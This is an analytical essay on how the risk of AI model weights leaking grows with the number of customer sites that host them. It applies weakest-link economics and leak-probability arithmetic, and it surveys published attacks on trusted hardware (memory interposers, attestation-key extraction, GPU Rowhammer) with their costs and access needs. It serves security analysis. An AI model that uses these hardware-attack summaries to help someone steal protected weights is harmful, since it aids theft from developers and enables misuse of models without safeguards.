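Three of the four known leaks involved models that the developer had shared with outsiders. This fits the fourth premise, that each additional site brings another chance of failure. These leaks are not enough to estimate that chance, because nobody has counted the models that developers shared in similar ways without a leak. The fourth leak was of NovelAI's model, which the company had given to no one.

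The number of holders is also hard to separate from how carefully they guarded the weights. The recipients of LLaMA and the Mistral model had files that they could read and copy, and Stability AI was about to publish its model anyway. Developers who care less about keeping a model secret may both share it more widely and guard it less carefully. The leading models that companies offer only through their own services have had fewer holders and stronger protection, and either difference could explain why there has been no confirmed leak of those models.

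Posting weights online reveals the leak, but a secret theft enters the record only if the victim notices it and somebody makes it public. Suppose each secret theft has a one in five chance of becoming public, independently of the others. If there had been three, the chance that none was known would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The one in five figure is an assumption, but the example shows that several thefts could have happened without any becoming public. It isn't evidence that they did. Strong defences are not a safe explanation for the lack of known cases, because Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

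None of the four leaks involved a sealed deployment. The Mistral customer's employee could upload the weights because they were in a readable file. An employee at a bank with a sealed Gemini server would first have to defeat the trusted hardware, which is much harder. The leaks are a better guide to sites where staff can read the weights, which may include Los Alamos. By Mensch's account, the person who leaked Mistral's model was an enthusiast, not a spy or a professional thief. Every new customer adds people who might leak a model with no prospect of profit, and the hardware at a sealed site has to stop them too.

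## The weakest site: how the number of deployments changes the odds

Even if a bank guards its Gemini server perfectly, the weights can still leak from another customer's site. The model stays secret only if no site leaks it, and the chance of every site avoiding a leak is never higher than the chance of the weakest site avoiding one. If one site has an 80% chance of getting through the year without a leak, the chance that all of them do is at most 80%, however good the others are.

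### The lowest dyke

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this structure with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea floods the whole island once it gets over the lowest dyke, so the height of that dyke determines how safe everyone is. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his 1983 paper, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the rule as *X* = min *x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is inhabitant *i*'s contribution and *X* is the protection everyone gets.

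Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, describes two landowners on an island. One is nervous about the sea and would pay for a high dyke, but the other cares less and builds a low one. The nervous owner then has no reason to build higher than that, because the water would come in over the neighbour's dyke. The island gets less protection than the two owners together would have been willing to pay for.

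Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people. If the system is only as good as the least effort that anyone makes, participant *i* can expect a payoff of

*v*ᵢ × *P*(min(*x*₁, *x*₂)) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Here *P* is the probability that the system works, *v*ᵢ is what participant *i* gains if it does, and *c*ᵢ is the cost of each unit of effort *x*ᵢ. Participants stop adding effort when the next unit would cost more than it brings in, so those with a lower ratio of benefit to cost stop sooner. Since nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, reliability is at best the level preferred by the participant with the lowest ratio. If the participants acted as a group, they would weigh their combined benefits against their combined costs, and would choose a higher level whenever their individual ratios differ.

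Unequal stakes cause this shortfall, not ordinary free riding. Nobody on Anarchia can leave the work to others and enjoy the result, because a gap in one person's dyke floods that person too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found in the laboratory that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule, as predicted. Varian also showed that participants with identical costs and benefits choose the level that is best for the group.

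### Why a host may spend too little

The companies in a sealed deployment have different amounts to lose if the weights leak. The developer loses its lead over competitors, and the public may suffer from misuse of a model without safeguards. The host might lose a contract and some of its reputation, but it didn't pay to train the model.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a leak would cost everyone combined $100 million a year, including $1 million for the host. The host's site starts with a 16% chance of a leak each year, and every $50,000 of yearly security spending halves that chance.

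The first $50,000 lowers the chance from 16% to 8%, which saves the host $80,000 on average. The next $50,000 would lower it from 8% to 4% and save only $40,000, so the host stops at 8%. If the host had to bear the whole $100 million loss, it would spend $400,000 in total and lower the chance to about 0.06%. Both choices make financial sense for the host.

The real position is better than this for two reasons. The first is that hosts have their own secrets to protect. Brooks objects that the nervous owner on Anarchia could stay dry whatever the neighbour did by building a dyke around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. A bank can protect its own data in this way, and probably bought a sealed server for that reason, but it can't stop another customer from leaking the weights. Guards and a well-defended network keep outsiders away from both the data and the weights.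 The bank has much less reason to pay for measures to stop its own staff from opening the server, because they may already be allowed to see the data.

The developer can also set the standard itself. Varian considered two legal rules for weakest-link systems. Under strict liability, one party pays for any failure, however careful it has been. This doesn't work well, because the other party expects compensation and so has little reason to make an effort. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of care, and only a party that falls below it has to pay. Each party then does best by meeting the standard, provided the others do.

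A contract can do much the same. RAND recommends that any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach the weights match the developer's own security, and that the developer verify this. Google also controls the hardware and setup of its connected Gemini servers, which takes some decisions away from the customer. Penalties are less effective because a small host cannot pay for a $100 million loss. The developer would also have to prove which site leaked, and it can't tell from the weights alone unless it has marked each copy.

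### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that every site has the same probability *p* of leaking the weights in a year, and that what happens at one site has no effect on the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* sites takes three steps to work out:

1. One site gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − *p*.
2. Because the sites are independent, the probability that all of them do is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
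3. In every other case at least one site leaks, so the probability of a leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To keep the total at *T*, a developer can rearrange the formula to find the highest leak probability each site can have, which is 1 − (1 − *T*)^(1/*n*). The table shows both calculations, the first assuming a leak probability of 1% a year at each site and the second a target of 5% a year for all the sites together.

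| Sites | Chance of at least one leak in a year, at 1% per site | Per-site probability that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.051% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.010% |

If each site has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, a leak becomes more likely than not at 69 sites. With 100 sites, an average of one site leaks per year, but the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 63%, because some years have two or more leaking sites and others have none.

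The last column may be the more useful one for a developer. A single site that leaks once in 20 years on average meets the 5% target. With 10 sites, each must leak only once in about 195 years, and with 100 sites, once in about 1,950 years. Every tenfold increase in the number of sites requires each site to be about ten times as secure, including the new ones, whose operators may have no experience guarding anything so valuable.

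The assumption of independence fails when sites share a flaw. *p* may also change as a developer adds sites, depending on who causes the leak.

RAND asked experts to score how likely different kinds of attackers were to succeed with different methods. The scores describe a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is higher if many are likely. The same formula applies, with attempts in place of sites. If each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts in a year succeeds is about 1%.

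Each new site brings its own staff, technicians and visitors, so the opportunities for leaks through bribery, grudges or mistakes grow with the number of sites. The formula fits these leaks well. But an intelligence agency that can make 20 attempts a year can't make more just because the developer adds a site. If all sites were equally secure, its 20 attempts would have the same 1% chance whether it aimed them at one site or spread them over 100.

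Extra sites still help the agency, because real sites are not equally secure and it can choose among them. If it can tell which site is weakest, it will make all its attempts there, and its chance of success will depend on that site alone, as the safety of Anarchia depends on the lowest dyke. More sites therefore raise the odds of theft both by adding people who might leak the weights and by giving a determined attacker a better chance of finding a site that is easy to break into.

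### One weak site among a hundred

When sites differ in risk, the chance that none of them leaks is the product of each site's own chance of not leaking. If 99 sites each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a leak and one has a 20% chance, the chance that none of the 99 leaks in a year is 0.999⁹⁹, or about 90.6%. Multiplying by the weak site's 80% chance of not leaking gives 72.5%, so the chance of a leak somewhere is about 27.5%. The weak site nearly triples the risk, which would be 9.4% without it.

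An average security level can hide that customer. RAND defines five levels, from the first, which is likely to stop only amateurs, to the fifth, which might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If an auditor finds 99 sites at level four and one at level one, the average is 3.97, and 99% of the sites meet the level-four standard. Neither figure would change much if the weak site were at level three, although an ordinary criminal group could then find it much harder to get in. Even if the developer made the other 99 sites perfect, the weak one would keep the total risk at 20%.

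Averaging the leak probabilities themselves works better. The mean in the example is about 0.3%, and 100 sites each with this probability would have a 25.9% chance of a leak, slightly below the true 27.5%. But developers have audit results, not known probabilities, and they could not use the mean to decide where to spend money. Halving the leak probability at all 99 good sites would reduce the overall chance of a leak to 23.9%. Bringing the one weak site up to the others' standard would reduce it to 9.5%.

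A developer with more customers is also more likely to have a weak site among them. Varian found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because the worst member of a larger group is usually worse. Suppose that one customer in 50 is careless enough to have a 20% chance of a leak, that the rest have a 0.1% chance, and that the developer cannot tell them apart in advance. The chance that at least one customer is careless is 18% with 10 customers and 87% with 100. The chance of at least one leak rises from about 5% to 39%.

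The choice of customers therefore matters at least as much as their number. A developer could be safer with ten sites chosen for their security than with three chosen because the customers have large budgets. A developer that starts with its most careful customers, such as national laboratories and large banks, may also have a misleadingly good security record at first, because later customers are likely to be less careful.

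### What one more site adds

A new site changes the outcome only if all the earlier sites stay secure, because otherwise the model has already leaked. The *n*th site therefore adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ to the total probability of a leak. At 1% per site, the first site adds one percentage point, the tenth adds about 0.91, the hundredth about 0.37 and the five-hundredth less than 0.01.

The five-hundredth site is no safer than the first, but it adds almost nothing to the total risk because the other 499 have already brought the chance of a leak above 99%. The difference between early and late sites is much smaller for a developer that has kept its sites secure. If each site has only a 0.05% chance of a leak, the total for 100 sites is about 5%, and the hundredth site adds 0.048 percentage points, nearly as much as the first site's 0.05. A new site adds much less risk than the first only when the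 existing sites already make a leak likely.

This calculation counts only the chance of at least one leak, which is reasonable if the thief publishes the weights. If the thief keeps them secret, a second leak can do separate harm, perhaps by giving a hostile government what only a criminal group had before. The calculation then understates the risk from adding more sites, because the average number of leaking sites rises in proportion to the total, from one a year with 100 sites to five a year with 500.

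A host also gains less from being careful when many other sites hold the same weights. If 99 other sites each have a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, there is only a 37% chance that none of them does. For a host that wants the model to stay secret, perhaps because it fears what criminals would do with it, precautions therefore make a difference in just over a third of years, because in the rest the weights leak from another site. A host that fears blame for a leak from its own building has a reason to take care that depends less on the other sites, as long as investigators can trace the leak.

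### Extra copies and the case for few systems

RAND reached a similar conclusion about copies inside a developer's own company. Its list of 38 ways to steal weights includes finding an additional copy that is less secure than the main one. RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from such a copy even if the system's security is otherwise comprehensive. Strong protection against one type of attack also does not make up for weak protection against another.

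RAND supports this with leaks of other kinds of data, none of which required anyone to defeat the protection around the main copy. Somebody stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers got into backups of Uber's user databases that the company kept in a less secure environment. In 2017 an employee of Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

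The copies in these cases were neglected, whereas in a sealed deployment the developer knows where every server is, encrypts the weights and decides what software may open them. The cases show that an extra copy can undo good security elsewhere, but they provide little evidence about how often a well-designed extra copy would do so.

RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of systems with controlled access and monitoring. It calls this critical even at its second security level, because many other protections depend on it. At the third level, meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, the weights should be in a few centrally managed places. Several people, including a senior executive, should have to approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people should be able to make one. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have any access to the weights.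 Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

RAND lists running models on other organisations' premises as one of five settings that need protection, and does not rule it out. But under its third security level, no third-party service should have access to the weights. A sealed site can meet that condition only while the trusted hardware keeps the host out.

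In a later report, RAND contrasted weights with the research insights behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories and can leak through a chat or a glimpse of a screen. Weights are easier to protect because a company can keep them on a few secured servers. Each deployment at a customer's site reduces this advantage.

Spreading valuables across several places limits the loss from a single theft when each place holds only a share. A robber who empties one branch of a bank leaves the money in the other branches untouched. But every site that runs a model holds a full copy of the weights, so adding sites creates more places to rob without reducing what a robber can take from any of them. Having several sites can keep the service running if one fails, but it doesn't protect against theft.

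### Why nobody knows the per-site probability

The 1% in these examples is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often a site leaks. The examples show how risk grows with the number of sites, but they don't forecast the risk for any real deployment. If the true probability were 0.001% per site per year, 500 sites would have only a 0.5% chance of a leak in a year. If it were 10%, a leak would be more likely than not with seven sites.

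The usual way to estimate such a probability is to count past events, but none of the known leaks of model weights involved a sealed server. RAND's expert scores don't provide a probability either, because they are rough summaries of opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of them concern an attack on an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. One expert told RAND that on isolated, classified networks with tests for unwanted links to the internet, unintended communication happened about 300 times a year. This suggests that an air gap doesn't isolate a network completely, but an attacker would have to be ready to use an accidental connection before it could lead to a stolen model.

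Experience with sealed deployments will improve estimates of the leak probability only slowly. Suppose they had run for a total of 50 site-years, such as 25 sites for two years each, without a leak. If the true probability of a leak were 1% per site per year, this would happen about 61% of the time. If it were 5%, it would still happen about one time in 13. So 50 site-years without a leak could not firmly distinguish a probability at which 10 sites are fairly safe from one at which they have a 40% chance of at least one leak each year.

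Confirming the 0.05% that 100 sites need would take far longer. A developer would need about 6,000 site-years without a leak before it could reject any higher probability with 95% confidence, and it would have to be sure of noticing every leak. With 100 sites, that would take 60 years. Developers will therefore have to judge the security of their sites from the design of the hardware, break-in attempts by hired experts, and inspections of the weakest operators.

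## Flaws that open many sites at once

The earlier calculations for 100 sites assume that each site fails independently. But most sites use the same few processors and GPUs, the same firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) and the same programs for running the model. A flaw in any of these exposes every site that uses it at once.

### Shared and local causes

Let *q* be the chance that somebody exploits a shared flaw to take the weights in a given year, and *r* the chance that a site leaks them for a purely local reason, such as a dishonest employee. The model stays secret only if nobody exploits a shared flaw, which has probability 1 − *q*, and none of the *n* sites fails locally, which has probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of a leak is therefore

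1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ

The table uses *q* = 3% and *r* = 0.2%, which together give a single site a 3.2% chance of a leak. The last column shows the results if all of each site's 3.2% risk were local.

| Sites | Mostly shared risk | Entirely local risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 28% |
| 100 | 20.6% | 96% |

For a fixed risk per site, the number of sites matters less when the sites share more of that risk. A developer that knew only the 3.2% risk at each site, and assumed these risks were independent, would think a leak almost certain with 100 sites, when the true chance was about one in five.

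A shared flaw exposes every customer's server at once, whereas a local failure exposes one site, which the developer can close while the others keep running. Several thieves could exploit a shared flaw separately, and the developer may have to shut down the whole service to stop them. Even if all 100 hosts reduced their local risk to zero, the 3% risk from shared flaws would remain.

Shared flaws also make a clean record less reassuring. Running a hundred sites for a year gives a developer a hundred chances to see a local failure, but only one chance to see whether anybody exploits a shared flaw. With *q* at 3%, a developer would have a 54% chance of going 20 years without such an event, however many sites it had.

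Adding customers may also raise *q*. With servers in more buildings, more people can study the hardware, and more of them may have a reason to. If expanding from 10 sites to 100 raised *q* from 3% to 10%, the total risk at 100 sites would be 26% instead of 20.6%.

### The customer as attacker

A customer that keeps a server in its own building can have months to attack it, whereas a burglar in a data centre may have a few minutes. The customer can also buy similar machines to practise on, and it controls the software outside the enclave, including the hypervisor, the program that runs the server's virtual machines.

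This matters even when customers are honest. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and orders from police or governments among the ways to get physical access to a server. A bank that would never open its Gemini server might have to hand it over to its own government. Someone who hacks the customer's network, by contrast, gets control of the software but not physical access to the machine.

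The makers of trusted hardware designed it for a different situation, one in which a host may run malicious software but will not tamper with the equipment. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), which describes a design for protecting workloads such as closed models on other people's servers, is unusually open about this assumption. The cloud company that owns the machines usually also runs the hypervisor. The design treats the company as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor but trusted as the owner of the machines, so it leaves physical attacks out of scope.

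This is a sensible compromise for a large cloud company, which has guards, thousands of customers and a reputation to protect, but much less so when the customer owns the building and is the one the developer wants to keep out.

Intel's early enclaves on ordinary PCs offered stronger protection. They encrypted the same data differently each time they wrote it to memory, and they could detect an attempt to substitute old data. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that Intel gave up these protections on servers to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A trillion-weight model is about four thousand times larger than 512 megabytes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) adds that Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly because it was slow.

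### Cheap attacks on server memory

Most of an enclave's data sits in memory modules outside the processor, which encrypts the data before sending it there. Current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. The processors also cannot always detect when the data they read back is out of date. Researchers have exploited these weaknesses with small devices fitted between the processor and its memory.

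The table covers four attacks. The cost figure for BadRAM comes from SecurityWeek, the figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, and the other two come from the researchers themselves.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Under $10 | The memory modules or, on some machines, only privileged software | Protected memory and attestation on AMD servers |
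| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | The motherboard, for a limited time | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | The memory modules, plus control of the operating system | Secret keys on current Intel and AMD servers, including Intel's attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | One short visit, plus control of the host's software | Protected virtual machines on current Intel and AMD servers, and forged attestation on Intel's |

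These prices exclude the researchers' time, and the DDRop figure also excludes assembly. But the DDRop team has published its designs and software, so anyone copying the device can skip most of the development. Before TEE.fail, researchers had estimated that equipment for watching server memory cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

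TEE.fail matters most for a sealed deployment because it can expose attestation keys. The researchers extracted one from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's system still rated as trustworthy. With such a key, a thief can forge an attestation for a computer that has no enclave and use it to request the key that decrypts the weights. The thief would also need the encrypted file, but might never have to open the sealed server.

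A developer can reduce this danger by accepting only machines on a list, which is practical for sealed deployments because they have few servers. Sakurai proposes a more general version, in which an organisation signs a certificate for each processor it manages. An outsider's machine then fails the check even if it produces a convincing attestation. But the scheme assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's own machines, so while it would stop a stranger from posing as a bank's server, it wouldn't stop the bank from tampering with its own servers.

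Chuang and colleagues also obtained the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain system with a market value of $57 million, by breaking into the enclave on one computer. The key was a global secret, like a model's weights, because every computer that validates the network's transactions kept a copy in its enclave.

None of these teams took a commercial model's weights from a sealed server, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. Google's connected Gemini servers contain Intel processors and rely on Intel's attestation, so these findings are probably relevant to them. The servers may have further defences, such as the tamper detection that Cirrascale describes, but nobody has published a test of those.

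### How the chipmakers replied

AMD released new firmware to fix BadRAM, but not Battering RAM. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), the company said it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM because the attack was outside its published threat model. It said the same about TEE.fail four weeks later in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

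Intel (2025) likewise said that a 2021 publication had already excluded such attacks. It described its server memory encryption as offering "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position for its newer processors. Intel recommended an optional integrity mode on recent models, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported that the DDRop team read a victim's memory only in Intel's default mode, but the team's forged attestation also worked in the stronger mode.

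Neither company therefore promised to protect these servers against physical attack, though both can still choose to do more. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another physical attack, even though AMD considered that attack out of scope. But updates can't fix every flaw. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in its current processors, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

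Intel also advises customers to find out how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. A developer whose model runs on a customer's premises has to trust that customer to protect the hardware.

### Attacks that need only software

A malicious host may not need to open the server. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that gives a cloud host full access to protected virtual machines on AMD servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports a related flaw that let a malicious hypervisor make AMD's security processor use out-of-date data. The attack succeeded every time and needed no physical access. AMD accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory. A third attack from the same family, XCA's *Mior* (2026), followed in September.

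These attacks defeat hardware that is meant to withstand a host with full control of the hypervisor. They also increase the number of potential thieves, because an intruder who has taken over a customer's server could use them from another continent. However, chipmakers can often fix such flaws with an update.

The shared weakness can also lie in a protocol used with several makers' chips. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covered research into a method many systems use to connect securely to an enclave. An attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked a genuine one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected products included a system Meta built for WhatsApp. If a sealed deployment used the same method to deliver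 keys, the compromised machine might receive them.

### What happens on the GPU

The weights are in the GPU's memory most of the time, and sources disagree about how well NVIDIA's confidential mode protects them there. Asad and colleagues write that the GPU encrypts its memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that the GPU only controls access to its memory and that the weights there are unencrypted. *CloakLM* is more convincing because it explains that the chip reads the weights for every answer and that decrypting them each time would be too slow. It warns that someone who probed the hardware could therefore read the weights directly. This would be harder than attaching a device to ordinary memory, because an H100 or H200 has its memory in the same sealed package as the processor, with no slot in between.

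Recent attacks on GPUs have used Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of it. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how a program on a workstation GPU gained access to all of the GPU's memory and recovered another program's secret keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The keys were hard to capture because they existed for less than a millisecond, while copying the whole memory took more than ten seconds. Model weights stay in memory for as long as the model is running, so a thief would have time to copy them.

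Amir (2026) notes in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that NVIDIA had recommended error correction against Rowhammer attacks for a year. GPUThor then defeated it. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported that the attack also gained full control of the host computer. But the RTX A6000 is a workstation card with a different kind of memory from the H200. The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU, which a sealed server should not allow, so this research is only weak evidence about sealed deployments.

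No one has published a break of NVIDIA's data-centre memory, but that isn't strong evidence of safety either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult for researchers to inspect. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that when several users share the internal network of a newer Blackwell server, they can't yet use attestation to verify the software that controls traffic between the GPUs. The host runs that software.

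### What the research implies for *q*

Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers published at least eight ways to break the protection of server enclaves, so usable flaws are evidently common. A *q* as low as 3% is plausible only if people with access to a sealed server very rarely use such flaws to steal weights.

This weakens the reassuring part of the two-part model. While only a few experts know about a flaw, the risk depends mostly on them, and another customer adds little. Once anyone can look up a physical attack that no update can fix, the main uncertainty is whether any host will use it, and every new customer is another host that might. Although the hosts share the flaw, each decides separately whether to exploit it, so the formula for independent sites applies again. If each of 100 hosts had a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did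 would be 39%.

### One phone, every phone

A phone's owner can attack the models stored on it, and one break can affect many other phones. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) studies a service that Google added to Android in November 2024. The service uses a small model on the phone to detect nudity, and Google Messages blurs the images it flags.

The researchers searched the service's files on a Pixel 6 and found the model stored without encryption. They used the model to make tiny changes to harmless pictures that caused the app to blur them. The same method can get explicit pictures past the filter. Since all Android devices share the model, a copy from one phone is enough to defeat the filter on all the others.

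SafetyCore had far weaker protection than a sealed server. The model was an ordinary file, so nobody needed to defeat an enclave or obtain a key. Encrypting the file would not have been enough, because someone with full control of a phone can copy the model as the software loads it, which an enclave is meant to prevent. The study therefore provides no estimate of how hard a sealed Gemini server would be to open.

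### Late fixes at disconnected sites

A firmware fix has to go from the chipmaker to the server manufacturer and then to the customer before it protects a model. For BadRAM, AMD released the last of the necessary firmware to server manufacturers on 1 October 2024. AMD announced the flaw publicly ten weeks later in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, which directed customers to their server's manufacturer for the update. Other fixes take longer. The Staleus researchers reported their discovery to AMD in September 2025 and presented it in August 2026.

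The developer can require the update at connected sites. AMD's attestation report shows whether a machine has completed the check that guards against BadRAM, so a key management system could withhold keys from machines that haven't. A customer who delayed the update would then be unable to use the model.

An air-gapped site has to wait for a technician, a brief private connection or a replacement server to deliver a security fix. Suppose a developer has 100 such sites and visits each one every 90 days, with the visits spread evenly. When a fix comes out, the average site waits 45 days for it, so together the sites spend about 12 site-years running with a flaw that attackers can read about. If 100 connected sites received the fix within two days, the total would be about half a site-year. A thief needs only one site and may choose the last to receive the fix, which waits almost the full 90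 days. A host that wanted to exploit the flaw could also find reasons to postpone the visit.

Developers could shorten these delays by visiting more often, but each visit requires somebody to handle the machine or connect it to something. An air gap keeps remote attackers out but leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so it helps most where the developer trusts the host and fears outsiders. When a physical attack has no available fix, connected and air-gapped sites both stay vulnerable until the developer replaces the hardware.

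### Does varied hardware help?

Using different hardware at different sites seems to address shared flaws. Staleus, for example, does not affect Intel's or Arm's enclaves. A developer with half its sites on AMD processors and half on Intel could shut down the AMD half, keep serving the other customers and repair fewer machines. The developer might also act sooner if it could keep part of the service running.

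But using several types of hardware doesn't reduce the chance of at least one leak, because the weights are the same on all of them. Suppose each type has a 10% chance a year of having a flaw that its hosts learn about, and each host with an affected machine has a 1% chance of exploiting it. With 100 sites on one type, the yearly chance of a leak from such a flaw is 6.3%. With 50 sites on each of two types, it is 7.7%. Splitting the sites halves the number of hosts who can exploit any one flaw, but doubles the number of possible flaws. If the two types are equally secure and their flaws are independent, splitting never lowers the total chance, whatever the percentages. If one type is more secure, the developer would do better to use it everywhere.

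Hardware from different brands may still share flaws. TEE.fail and DDRop affected both Intel and AMD because the two companies made similar compromises to protect large memories. Each extra type of hardware also needs its own attestation rules and updates. Jain and colleagues warn that, within a single deployment, one accelerator outside the protected system breaks the chain of protection.

Variety would help much more if a thief had to defeat two different protections at the same site. If each had an independent 3% chance of failing, both would fail only 0.09% of the time. But a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU may not require a thief to defeat both companies' protections. After breaking only the Intel side, Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with a forged Intel attestation and a genuine NVIDIA one from a different computer. They could then run programs on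 a GPU without its protection.

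## How the value of a model changes attack and the time that matters

The per-site leak probability *p* depends on the attacker as well as the hardware, because a hardware flaw endangers a model only if somebody able to exploit it wants what the server holds. When RAND asked experts to score methods of attack, each score combined three judgments: whether the target had the weakness, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. Only the first is about the site, while the other two depend on who is attacking and how badly they want the model.

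### Five categories of attacker

RAND classifies attackers by what they can put into a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, give the definitions in full:

| Category | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
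| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Category 3 includes insiders, who may have little money or skill but already have access. RAND groups them with criminal syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. At a sealed site, the insiders include the host's technicians.

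The most capable states can each run more than 100 category 4 operations a year, but all of them together run only a handful in category 5. They have to choose their targets, so the value of a model affects which kind of attack it faces. An agency might not bother with a server that holds a small, ageing model, but it might use one of the few category 5 operations on the same server if it held the best model in the world.

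### The low cost of a state's next attack

Security teams often judge a system's security by what it would cost to break in. In RAND's example, they might estimate that a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. RAND warns that such estimates mislead when the attacker is a state. Intelligence agencies maintain their tools and reuse them many times, so one more attack costs them far less than building the capability did.

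Very large budgets pay for those tools. RAND cites the US Department of Defense's allocation of at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million. The category 4 budget of $10 million also makes sense only for an attacker that already has its tools. Split among 100 people working for a year, it comes to $100,000 each, which would cover little beyond their salaries.

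Suppose an agency spends $20 million developing a way to read the protected memory of a sealed server, and then $500,000 each time it uses the method. The first theft costs $20.5 million and the second $500,000. A model could therefore be at risk even if nobody would pay $20 million to steal it, especially if the agency had built the tool to read some other organisation's data.

### What a thief will spend

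A simple contest shows how value affects the odds. An attacker chooses how much effort *e* to spend on one site, at a cost of *c* per unit. The site has a defence *d*, measured in the same units. The attacker succeeds with probability *e*/(*e* + *d*), so effort equal to the defence gives an even chance. Success brings a gain of *V*, and the attacker's expected profit is

*V* × *e*/(*e* + *d*) − *ce*

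The best level of effort follows in three steps:

1. One more unit of effort raises the chance of success by *d*/(*e* + *d*)², which is worth *Vd*/(*e* + *d*)² to the attacker.
2. The attacker keeps adding effort until the next unit is worth only its cost, *c*. At that point (*e* + *d*)² = *Vd*/*c*, so the best effort is √(*Vd*/*c*) − *d*.
3. The chance of failure, *d*/(*e* + *d*), is then √(*cd*/*V*), and the chance of success is 1 − √(*cd*/*V*).

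The product *cd* is what the attacker would have to pay to match the defence. If *V* is no higher than *cd*, even the first unit of effort costs more than it brings in, so the attacker does best not to attack. The table assumes that *cd* is $25 million.

| Value to the thief | Thief's best spending | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million or less | Nothing | 0% |
| $50 million | $10 million | 29% |
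| $100 million | $25 million | 50% |
| $400 million | $75 million | 75% |

The defence is the same in every row. The chance of a successful theft rises from 0% to 75% only because the model is worth more and the thief spends more to steal it.

Lowering the attacker's costs has the same effect as raising the model's value, because only the ratio of *cd* to *V* matters. A state whose existing tools cut its unit cost to a quarter of an ordinary attacker's has a 75% chance of taking the $100 million model, the same chance an ordinary attacker has of taking the $400 million one.

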